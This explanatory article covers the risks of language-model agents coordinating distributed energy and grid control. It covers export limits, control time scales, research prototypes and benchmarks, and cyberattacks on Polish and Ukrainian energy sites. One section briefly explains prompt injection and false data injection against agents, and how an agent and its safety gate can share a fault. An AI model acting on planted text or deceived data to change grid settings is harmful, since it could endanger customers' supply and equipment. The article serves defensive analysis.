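# Risks of language model agents coordinating distributed energy and other critical infrastructure

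## What does coordinating distributed energy involve?

Distributed energy resources (DERs) are small generators, batteries and controllable loads, such as rooftop solar panels, home batteries, electric vehicle chargers and flexible appliances. They connect to the local distribution grid, the wires that run from a substation to homes and businesses. Coordinating them means deciding, many times a day, how much power each may feed in or draw out, so that the local wires stay within their limits and supply across the wider grid matches demand. Grid companies do this with conventional software and human staff. Researchers are now testing whether agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over part of the work by reading a request, running the grid calculations and proposing an action. The damage a bad proposal could do depends mostly on where the agent sits in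 the control system and whose data it relies on.

Engineers planned distribution grids for power that flowed one way, from large power stations to customers. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026), a report for Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes how rooftop solar can reverse that flow. At midday, households with panels can export more power than the neighbourhood uses, and the excess flows back towards the substation. This can cause excessive voltage, overloaded transformers and uneven loading of the three phases, the separate conductors that carry alternating current.

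### A midday request on one feeder

Consider a single feeder, a line that leaves a substation and branches out to its customers, at noon on a sunny day. Pushing power back up the line takes a higher voltage at the house than at the substation. Engineers approximate the rise as

ΔV ≈ R·P + X·Q

with every quantity expressed per unit (pu), as a fraction of its nominal value. P is the exported power, and R and X are the resistance and reactance of the line back to the substation. Q is reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth without delivering net energy but does shift the voltage. R and X grow with distance, so the same rooftop system raises the voltage more at the far end of a feeder than near its start. The household's inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current, offers two remedies: it can export less, or it can absorb reactive power and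 so make Q negative.

The operator has to keep every customer's voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit (pu), which is 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) takes this range from the US voltage standard.

So the operator limits exports. The older method is a fixed cap, such as 5 kW per phase in Australia. The cap has to be low enough for the worst conditions, so it wastes capacity the rest of the time. The newer method is a dynamic operating envelope, a cap that the operator recalculates as conditions change. In the routine Nimalsiri and colleagues describe, the operator estimates how much solar power the neighbourhood can take, divides the spare capacity among the participating sites and sends each inverter a limit that is valid for a set period. The inverter acknowledges the limit, adjusts its output and reports what it is exporting. Energex, in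 Queensland, updates the limits every 5 minutes, and SA Power Networks, in South Australia, every 15 minutes. An inverter that cannot refresh its limit in time must drop to a low fixed one, such as 1.5 kW per phase.

An aggregator is a company that controls many DERs and sells their combined output or flexibility, often on the wholesale market. It can't sell power that its customers aren't allowed to export, so it asks the operator to lift the cap. Xia simulated this situation on a feeder with 26 solar installations and a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. Each request covers two to five installations that the operator is limiting to a fifth or less of what the sunlight would allow.

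Someone must now decide whether the voltage will stay within the allowed band. To do this, they add the rise that the extra export will cause to the highest voltage currently on the feeder. If that voltage is 1.038 pu and the release adds 0.010, the result is 1.048 and the operator can agree. If the true starting voltage is 1.042, the same release raises it to 1.052 and some household's voltage is over the limit. The two starting voltages differ by about half a volt on a 120-volt supply, only slightly more than the typical 0.3% error that Xia assumes for the operator's own voltage measurements.

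Nobody measures the whole feeder directly. The distribution operator, the company that runs the local wires, has its own instruments in only a few places. In Xia's model, they are at the substation, the voltage regulators and four switches. The instruments report through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which operators use to collect measurements from remote equipment and send it commands. The operator also keeps the network records, which list each house's phase, each cable's electrical properties and each inverter's settings.

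Solar inverters measure their own power and voltage and send the readings to the equipment vendor's cloud (the manufacturer's internet servers). The operator gets the readings from there or from the aggregator. The operator mostly has to forecast household consumption, with an error that Xia sets at 30%. Smart meters could resolve many uncertainties about voltage, but a reading on demand takes minutes. Software combines the available data into a state estimate, which is the most likely set of voltages and flows. Bad-data detection flags measurements that disagree with this estimate.

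According to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021), the distribution system operator is responsible for calculating and issuing the limits, and the aggregator for managing customers' devices within them. Aggregators could hardly calculate the limits themselves because, according to the same article, they don't have the data to model the network. An aggregator's request to export more is therefore not evidence that the feeder can take the extra power.

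All of this equipment is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, also counts systems that manage such devices remotely. On that reading, the vendor's cloud is OT too, although it may run in a data centre far from any substation.

### Which decisions can wait for a language model?

A decision about export limits can take a few minutes. Much else on a grid cannot.

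| Time scale | What happens | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to fractions of a second | Protection: relays disconnect a faulty line, or cut off some customers when frequency falls too far | A preset threshold in a local device |
| Seconds | Frequency response and automatic voltage regulation | A local controller, without outside instruction |
| Minutes | New export limits, voltage settings and dispatch (telling plants and batteries how much to produce) | Control-centre software, often with a human operator |
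| Hours to days | Planned outages, reserves and schedules | Staff, using forecasts and market results |

Frequency is the rate at which the current alternates, 60 cycles a second in North America, and it falls when demand exceeds supply. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, compares generator governors to cruise control in a car. When a large power station drops out, governors at the others start raising output within milliseconds to seconds. The control centre then makes its own correction over 1 to 10 minutes. SCADA is too slow for the governors' task because it typically polls each measuring point only every two to six seconds. According to ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), changes to power and voltage settings happen over minutes, often with an operator involved,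 and automatic controls handle anything faster.

A language model generates its answer piece by piece, which makes it too slow for the millisecond loops. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, also object that the same prompt can produce different outputs and that a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one. A language model by itself also lacks the mathematical proof, which conventional controllers often have, that the system will settle down after a disturbance.

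Du and Chan propose splitting the work. A fast conventional controller keeps the equipment stable, while the language model above it adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes. The last settings stay in force between calls to the model and when a call fails. They write the model's setting as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the error. If the fast controller responds smoothly to its settings, the resulting disturbance is at most a constant times the size of δ. Du and Chan call this stability argument a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the lack of formal proofs as the field's central open problem. They base the division of work on what existing theory can prove and don't claim that it reflects a fundamental limit, so the boundary could move.

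Designers of mobile phone networks divide the work in a similar way. In the designs that *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) reviews, the language model sets policy in a layer that works on time scales above one second, and lightweight controllers handle anything that has to happen faster.

A control layer that updates slowly can still do harm. An inverter will hold whatever export limit it receives, and the voltage responds almost at once. If the layer updates limits every 15 minutes, a wrong limit may stay in force until the next update.

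The candidate for the slower layers is a language model agent, a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, some of which may act on equipment. On the feeder, it would fetch the aggregator's request, run the state estimation and consult a grid twin, a computer model that predicts how the release would affect the voltage. It would then approve all or part of the request, reject it or pass it to a person. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, argue that trusted software should compute the numbers, never the language model, and that the numbers must pass a separate check before anyone relies on them. For an agent that can also change settings, the equivalent check is a safety gate, which sits outside the agent and approves or rejects each proposed action before it reaches equipment.

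### Central, distributed and hierarchical control

The operator described so far uses central control, in which a supervisory computer gathers measurements from all devices, solves one problem for the whole feeder and sends out commands. In *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control*, Rafy, Patari and Srivastava (2026) credit this approach with the widest view of the feeder, but the computer and its communication links are also a critical point of failure. The computer's load grows with every device, and *A Hierarchical Optimization Architecture for Large-Scale Power Networks* (2020) predicts that central designs will not cope with the rising volume of sensor data and decisions.

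At the other extreme, each inverter acts alone. In the version that Rafy and colleagues use, an inverter does nothing while its own voltage is close to the target, injects reactive power when the voltage is low, and absorbs it when the voltage is high, up to the limit of the device. This works even when every communication link is down, but no inverter has information about whether its neighbours have spare capacity.

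Distributed control lies between these extremes. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026) defines it as control in which controllers can communicate with one another. Each controller still computes its own commands, and might combine its own measurements with short messages from its electrical neighbours. The scheme has no central computer whose failure would stop it, but Rafy and colleagues list delay, a limited view of the feeder and sensitivity to lost or malicious messages among its weaknesses. Many such schemes rely on consensus, a procedure in which controllers exchange messages to reach a common value. Consensus manipulation means steering that value through false messages or a compromised controller.

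Hierarchical control combines these arrangements in layers. Annaswamy (2024), in *Resilience and Distributed Decision-making in a Renewable-rich Power Grid*, presents a design in which a manager in each home coordinates its devices, operators above them combine the offers of many homes, and the distribution operator trades with the wholesale market. Offers of flexibility pass up through the layers, and power settings and prices pass back down. Operators in the middle layer also exchange messages with their neighbours, so the design is partly distributed. She tested it in simulation on a feeder with 1,008 houses and 380 DERs.

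Existing schemes also mix central and local control. In the Australian schemes, the operator calculates the limits centrally, an aggregator may pass them on to the devices, and an inverter that loses contact falls back on its own rule. Rafy and colleagues propose making the switch between central and local control deliberate. A controller with suspicious readings would switch to local operation, and nearby controllers can form a temporary zone under a leader if a disturbance spreads.

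How many homes and devices a language model agent's mistakes affect depends on where it sits in this structure. An agent that manages one home can misjudge that home's rooftop solar. An agent at an aggregator could adjust thousands of devices on many feeders without the network data to see the effect, and one at the operator could change the limits that everyone else treats as safe.

### Four sources of harm

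Suppose the noon request goes badly and the feeder voltage reaches 1.06 pu. This could have several causes, which call for different defences.

An attacker outside the organisation may have broken into the control system. Annaswamy sorts attacks by what they do to signals. Disclosure attacks read them, deception attacks corrupt them, and disruption attacks block or delay them. An intruder who sends commands straight to the equipment does not need to go through an agent, and the defences in that case are access control, separated networks and authenticated commands.

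A deceived agent is a different problem because it uses legitimate access. False data injection means falsifying measurements so that a controller acts on a wrong picture of the grid. Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. In both cases the harmful command comes from an authorised source, so checking the sender's identity won't stop it. A false picture can also arise by accident, and Xia points out that malicious and accidental changes to a network record look the same in the evidence. A defence that depends on first guessing the motive will therefore miss some of both.

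Agents also make mistakes when their data is accurate and no one is attacking them. Rojas and colleagues had a language model schedule electric vehicle charging, both alone and with an optimisation program to do the arithmetic. Without the program, 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy went undelivered. Tools reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. The agent in *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), which uses specialised software for its calculations, gave the correct result in 95.8% of 120 runs on typical requests from operators. Most of the failures came from mistakes by the underlying language model, such as misinterpreting a request.

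The remaining source is a fault that many devices share. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail at once because they share a flaw, supplier, input or setting. One badly set inverter has little effect at the substation, but the same bad setting on every inverter of a popular model could change their output all at once. Even a sound safeguard can have this effect. If a cloud outage stopped thousands of inverters from receiving their limits at noon, each would fall back to its low fixed cap. This would protect the voltage on its own street, but together the inverters would suddenly take a block of solar power off the wider grid. An agent and its safety gate can also share a fault. If both rely on the same wrong estimate of the feeder's highest voltage, the error that leads the agent to propose the release will also lead the gate to approve it.

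## How far are language model agents used to run infrastructure?

Researchers have built language model agents that run grid studies, recommend actions and operate a whole grid, but only in simulation. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes the field as "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed". Utilities use AI mainly to forecast demand, inspect equipment and speed up new grid connections. The uses they described to reporters in autumn 2026 don't include a language model that controls equipment without supervision.

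The harm an agent could do depends on its authority. In handling the aggregator's noon request to export more solar power, an agent could answer the operator's question about which voltage limit applies, run the study that predicts the new voltage, or recommend releasing half of the capacity. With more authority, it could send the new export limits, either after a person approves them or without approval.

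### Agents that run studies and give advice

*eGridGPT*, from the US national laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), describes an assistant for control-room operators. The assistant analyses operating procedures, simulates the options on a digital twin of the grid and recommends one, but the operator makes the decision. NLR presents eGridGPT as the first research effort to bring language models into the grid control room.

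Argonne, another US national laboratory, has built a system of agents that runs power grid studies on request. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes it as an early prototype. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, such as to solve a standard test grid and then raise the demand at one bus (a connection point in a grid model). One agent handles optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. Another simulates the loss of each line or transformer in turn. The language model chooses which program to run and explains the output, but every number has to come from the program. Before an agent uses a result, software checks that the calculation has converged and that the power flows balance.

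All six language models that Jin and colleagues tried solved the optimal power flow problem for a 118-bus grid in every run. The researchers also asked each model for the five lines whose loss would do the most damage, a question for which they had no reference answer. Five models named the same five lines and found a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of those lines with another and reported a worst overload of 165%. An engineer who saw only that answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or found a problem that the others missed.

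A sample session in the same paper shows that a result can make no sense even when it comes from the right program. The agent reported a solved case with no violated limits, although total generation was about 374 megawatts below total demand. It pointed out the gap and listed possible explanations, such as a mismatch in how the software reported the totals. Someone would still have to find out which explanation was right before using the result.

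A similarly named system, *Grid-Mind* (2026), checks whether a new plant or large customer can connect to the grid safely. It passed 49 of its developers' 56 regression tests, which check that changes to the software have not broken anything.

Ren, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Balance Energy Systems?*, gave the language model a much narrower job. They studied unit commitment, which means deciding which power stations to start before knowing how hard the wind will blow. Their scheduling program considers five possible wind outcomes, initially giving the middle one a probability of 40% and the two extremes about 6% each. GPT-4 examines past forecast errors and revises the five probabilities, and a second agent formats them. A conventional solver then makes the schedule, so poor probabilities from GPT-4 can make it more expensive or leave more demand unserved,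 but they can't push a generator beyond the limits in the solver.

The simulation covered one day on a system with three generators and up to 20 gigawatts of wind. In the baseline, which used fixed probabilities, the system had to cut off 3.04 gigawatt-hours of demand. When GPT-4 revised the probabilities, the average over ten trials was 2.24 gigawatt-hours, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The average cost fell by about 1.1%, from $187.7 million to $185.6 million, although one of the ten trials cost more than the baseline. The comparison doesn't show that a language model was needed, because the baseline never updated its probabilities and an ordinary statistical formula could also adjust them to past errors.

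### Agents that act on a simulated grid

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, let a language model plan the repair of a grid in trouble. The trouble might be a voltage outside its limits, an overloaded line or a group of buses that a fault has disconnected. Five agents work in a loop:

1. The Topology agent reads the grid data and lists the violations.
2. The Planner, where the language model does its main work, receives the list and the available actions, and returns a sequence of commands. Its instructions tell it to try switching lines first, then to use batteries, and to cut customers' demand only after that.
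3. The Executor checks that each command is valid and applies it to a sandbox, a separate copy of the grid model. A power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages and flows.
4. The Validator analyses the whole grid again. If the plan has removed the violations without creating new ones, the Validator approves it. If the plan has failed to improve the grid or made it worse, the software restores the earlier copy and the Planner tries again.
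5. The Summarizer explains the solution in plain language and saves the case as possible training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models as the Planner on three standard test grids: a 30-bus transmission grid, a European medium-voltage distribution grid and a 69-bus distribution grid. The seven scenarios included one with 29 violations at once and another in which a fault cut off 13 buses. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded every time. The other two were smaller models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. GPT-4.1 nano almost never chose to cut demand, which may explain some of its failures. The fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged less than 6 seconds, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged more than 16.

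Letting a language model test a fix and revise it probably matters a great deal. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes an experiment in which a model had to repair faulty grids without this, in a single attempt. In three sets of cases, it removed every violation 0%, 23% and 0% of the time.

Still, a perfect score for Grid-Agent means only that the violations disappeared from the model. The plan may not have been the cheapest or least disruptive, and Zhang and colleagues leave the comparison with standard optimisation programs to future work. They also let the Planner choose where to add batteries, whereas control-room operators can only use batteries that are already connected. The Validator is not an independent safety check, because it is part of the same system and uses the same grid model as the Planner. Zhang and colleagues call Grid-Agent an exploration,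 not a finished product.

Fixing a single emergency is also easier than running a grid for weeks. Learn to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of contests in which software must keep a simulated grid running as conditions change. The version in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) has 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators, and each run lasts 8,064 time steps. The software can change how lines connect at the substations, or how much each generator produces. The leading agents have used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and, more recently, searching ahead through possible actions, rather than language models.

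*Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models* (Ravichandran, 2025), an MIT thesis, tested language model agents on L2RPN, some with tools and some without. The agents did better in scenarios that required exploring different options, and struggled in steady-state operation. That is a serious weakness in a controller, because a grid spends most of its time in ordinary conditions. Limited computing power restricted the choice of model and the length of the scenarios, so newer models might do better.

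### How well do current models score?

PowerAgentBench tests whether an agent can carry out an engineering study and support its conclusions with calculations. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, asked agents which pairs of simultaneous failures would cause the worst overloads on a 39-bus grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. An agent may simulate only 80 of them before it submits the 20 it considers worst. A hidden program simulates all 1,035 pairs and calculates the score:

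score = (pairs among the true worst 20 that the agent both simulated and submitted) / 20

An agent gets no credit for guessing correctly, because it should not make claims about the security of a grid without doing the calculation. The table gives average scores over eight variants of the grid.

| Method | Share of the worst 20 pairs |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: simulate the failure of lines that already carry heavy loads | 52% |
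| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did well on some variants and badly on others, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. It missed many dangerous pairs, but the worst case it found was on average 96% as severe as the true worst case. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst pairs, but its main problem was that in most runs it never submitted a report.

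The agents could also have adjusted the generators to reduce the overloads, but none of the language models tried. A conventional program reduced the overloads by about 8% by adjusting the generators. Mylonas and colleagues include a mode in which a person must approve certain actions, but the agents in their published test did not use it. The test also omits voltage, which is the main constraint on a feeder with many solar panels.

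The companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), covers the seconds after a disturbance, when generators and inverters react to one another. Each agent received a computer model of a solar plant that failed all eight quality tests because its control settings were too aggressive. The agent could change only four settings and had five attempts to repair the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

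The second task was to rank ten short circuits by severity, simulate the worst three and test countermeasures. A run counted as complete if the agent finished every stage without breaking the rules, even if it ranked the short circuits wrongly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every run, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed 90%, and Haiku 4.5 completed 70%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, completed none.

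Agents score highest on small problems that come with all the necessary data. Trashchenkov assembled 41 types of task, including controlling voltage with inverters and scheduling electric vehicles that can feed power back to the grid. A program recalculates each answer and ignores the agent's explanation, so persuasive writing can't raise the score. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the public tasks and 0.995 on new ones.

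Cheaper models, which a small aggregator might prefer, averaged between 0.44 and 0.93. Their mistakes included a fault current a thousand times too small and schedules that took a battery beyond its charge limits. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one agent program and 0.44 in another, so testing a model alone is not enough to approve an agent that uses it.

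Coordinating distributed energy resources means comparing many devices. In *PowerBench* (2026), several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several devices together. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the information it needed, so better access to data would not have prevented them.

Most of these tests date from the first nine months of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since then. The scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

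### What do utilities use today?

Much of the AI on the grid is older than language models. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, manage vegetation near power lines and aggregate distributed resources. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists similar uses in grid operation, along with outage prediction, staff training and the detection of unusual patterns.

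Operators also don't need a language model to decide when to charge a battery. Engineers can write the battery's capacity, power limits and expected prices as equations, and an optimisation program then finds the most profitable schedule. Machine learning can supply the price forecast. The schedule will stay within every limit in the equations, but it will be poor if the forecast is wrong. Reinforcement learning is another option, but Ren and colleagues note that established optimisation methods still clearly outperform it at scheduling power stations.

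When a vendor calls its battery software "autonomous" or "AI-powered", it may mean any of these methods. The label doesn't establish that a language model makes the decisions or that nobody supervises them.

Several grid companies use AI to manage the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that Duke Energy and PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the US, have streamlined parts of the process this way. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for the same purpose, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026). Because this is planning work, a mistake could delay a project or let an unsuitable one through, but it would not immediately change the voltage customers receive.

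The US Department of Energy wants to go further. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools for connection studies, managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time. Funding these tools does not give them control of the grid, and Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), published in September, still describes AI that can modify grid operations as a possibility for more advanced systems.

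On 17 September 2026 New York State's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. It also asked for their policies and procedures. Utility Dive reports that Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid has used it to find spare capacity for large customers. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the lists will show how widely language models are used only if the utilities say which kind of AI each use involves.

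In buildings, too, most published work uses language models for studies rather than control. *From Transformers to Large Language Models* (Antonesi, Cioara and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 papers on the energy sector and found that most of the research on language models concerned building energy modelling. The models help to extract data, set up simulations and find errors in them. Some newer systems use several agents to automate the whole simulation or to recommend renovations. None of these tasks requires the authority to run the heating in an occupied building.

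### The case for using agents

If conventional software can already schedule batteries and calculate voltages, the argument for agents has to rest on the growing amount of work around those calculations. Ravichandran argues that human operators struggle to process the data modern grids produce, and that electrification and distributed resources make their decisions more complex. Antonesi and colleagues add that many older machine learning tools have trouble combining different kinds of information, such as weather data, satellite images and market reports.

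A language model can also take account of instructions that are hard to write as equations. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of protecting critical customers and avoiding switching near a vulnerable part of the grid. For the noon request, an agent could read a maintenance note about a faulty voltage regulator, include the fault in the study and explain to the operator why it recommends a smaller release. An optimisation program would account for the fault only if someone had entered it as data.

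Agents can also save engineers time by finding the right program, preparing the input and interpreting the output, although they don't speed up the calculation itself. In the sample session that Jin and colleagues printed, the agent took about 33 seconds to answer and reported a solving time of 3.4 seconds for the power-flow program. That is fast enough for updating export limits.

NREL expects generative AI to help with decisions and to improve state estimation where measurements are missing, but urges care in bringing it into critical infrastructure. Whether an agent reduces an operator's workload depends on how long its answer takes to check. Checking requires a record of what the agent read, which programs it ran and what they returned. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what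 an AI system had read and done, or why. Without that record, an operator would have to repeat the study or take the agent's answer on trust.

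## What do real attacks on grids and energy sites show?

Attackers have taken over the kinds of remote links and control systems that a language model agent would use to control grid equipment. In Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, attackers switched off customers' power. In Poland in 2025, attackers reached about 30 wind and solar farms and two heating plants, but nobody lost electricity or heat. There is no public record of an attack on a language model agent that was controlling grid equipment, because such agents still run almost entirely in simulation.

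### Poland, December 2025

The Polish attacks on 29 December, during a spell of cold and snow, targeted wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two combined heat and power (CHP) plants, which generate electricity and send the leftover heat to nearby buildings. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers set out to destroy data and equipment and never asked for a ransom.

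Attackers cut off contact between at least 30 wind and solar farms and their distribution system operators by disabling the controllers that send each farm's measurements to the operator and carry out the operator's commands. The turbines and panels kept generating, but the operators could no longer monitor or control the farms as intended, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in an alert reported by Utility Dive.

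The attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation too, according to CERT Polska. In two cases they also shut down protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment. Even so, CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time. The industrial security company Dragos warns in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that similar access to more sites at once could affect the grid's operation.

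The sites lacked basic defences. Many devices still had their factory passwords, and remote logins required no second proof of identity. CERT Polska adds that energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. Some controllers could check whether new control software was genuine, but nobody had switched the check on. At sites where the operator's workstation had a different password, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived.

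Polish grid operators also typically accept only a narrow data channel from each farm. CERT Polska considers this useful because it makes the operator's own network harder for an intruder at a farm to reach.

The attackers changed passwords and network addresses to slow the repairs. A controller that no longer starts can't be repaired remotely, and the substations at these farms normally have no staff, so someone has to travel to each one. Repairing 30 small sites can therefore take more work than repairing a single large site.

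At the larger CHP plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to erase the data on the company's computers. They had been exploring its network on and off since at least the spring. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the data destruction already under way on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again that day with a modified program and failed. They overwrote data on disks attached to one server, but the plant's customers did not lose heat.

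The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Poland's prime minister said in January 2026 that the attackers had hit two CHP plants (The Hacker News, 2026), but CERT Polska did not publish details of the second until August, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The intruders entered the plant's network on 18 December and spent about a week studying its equipment. On the morning of 29 December they stopped several industrial controllers. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use, so the plant could not generate electricity and heat together.

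Staff began the recovery at about 7:30 a.m., resetting the controllers and reloading backup copies of the control programs. The intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10, but the outage was short and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The weakness in this case was misplaced trust in a private communications network. Unrelated energy sites shared the network, and a configuration error left them without isolation from one another. The grid operator had set rules for the measurements and commands that crossed the network, but not for managing the communications equipment. CERT Polska now recommends isolating the connected devices from one another, allowing only connections on an approved list, and trusting the network no more than the internet. CERT Polska believes the same configuration is common in other countries.

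Officials have described the danger differently. A Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* also gives 500,000 as the number of people who could have lost electricity. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, however, said the system had never been at risk. CERT Polska reports that the larger plant supplies heat to roughly half a million customers. Its technical findings are better evidence of a serious threat to heating in midwinter than of a near-blackout.

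Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska compared the servers and routers behind the attacks with those of known groups and found a large overlap with those of a group that Western governments link to Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET, a security company whose software blocked the destructive program at a Polish energy company, studied the program and attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Dragos, which took part in the response, named a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

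In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Poland's grid. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that a month earlier President Vladimir Putin had dismissed European accusations of sabotage as baseless. The technical findings don't necessarily contradict each other. ESET attributes only the destructive program to Sandworm and says another group may have prepared the attack, while CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part. The sites need the same defences whichever agency was behind the attack.

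### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 230,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for one to six hours. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, gives the number as about 225,000. The attackers struck the companies within 30 minutes of each other, using valid login details they had obtained in advance to open circuit breakers remotely. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours.

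*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, concludes that the attackers caused the outage themselves by operating the control system much as a dispatcher would. Early reports had blamed malicious software found on the companies' computers. That software helped the attackers to get in and to delay repairs, but it could not have caused the outage. The breakers opened because they received valid commands from valid accounts, so a defence that looked only for malicious programs would have missed the step that cut the power.

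The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, disabled communications devices at substations and interfered with the backup power for the companies' servers. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages. Staff switched to manual operation in response.

Kessler (2016), in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*, points out that for most customers the outage was an ordinary winter power cut that lasted less than six hours, but the power companies were still operating their grids under constraints two months later. The undelivered electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption. SANS and E-ISAC therefore rate the effect on the national power system as low, though they expect that the companies would call it high or critical.

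The 2016 attack hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv, just before midnight on 17 December. The attackers opened its breakers, cutting off about a fifth of the electricity the capital was using at the time. They also disabled the computers staff used to monitor the substation and tried to disable its protection relays. Power returned after just over an hour.

A later analysis of the logs concluded that the attackers wanted staff to restore power without noticing that the protection was gone. A fault could then have injured people and damaged equipment, and repairs might have taken weeks or months. The attempt on the relays failed because the attackers made a mistake. Although this attack cut power for only about an hour, it may have come closer to causing lasting damage than the one a year earlier, which caused a longer outage.

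Attacks caused blackouts in Ukraine but not in Poland, largely because of where the attackers were in the control system. Each Ukrainian control centre could command many substations, and opening a substation's breakers cuts off customers immediately. In Poland, the attackers were at the edge of the grid, where each controller served one wind or solar farm. A farm that loses contact with the operator can keep running on its local controls. The comparison suggests that an agent in a control centre needs much tighter limits than one that manages a single site, even if both use the same language model.

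### Smaller cases at energy and water sites

Companies and authorities have described several other incidents in enough detail to compare what happened to the physical equipment.

| Case | Weakness | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar sites in the western US, March 2019 | Communications equipment lacked a security update | The control centre repeatedly lost contact with the sites for a few minutes; generation continued | Contact returned when the equipment restarted, and the company installed the update |
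| Wind turbines in Germany, February 2022 | About 5,800 turbines relied on the same satellite service | The manufacturer lost remote monitoring and control; the turbines kept running automatically | Replacing satellite equipment and restoring the links took weeks |
| Water system in Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | Poorly protected remote access | A water tank overflowed for at least half an hour | Staff disconnected the system and took over manually |
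| Dam in Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | A weak password | A valve released about 500 extra litres of water per second for four hours; nobody was hurt | Staff discovered the open valve and closed it |

Operators at the wind and solar sites could no longer monitor their equipment, but it kept running, as later happened in Poland. The German turbines were not the target of the attack on the satellite service, which coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Ukrainian military was among the service's users. The turbines had a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts, far more than a single wind farm control room would normally supervise. If they had needed a continuous remote signal to keep running, the attack could have removed a large amount of generation from the European grid.

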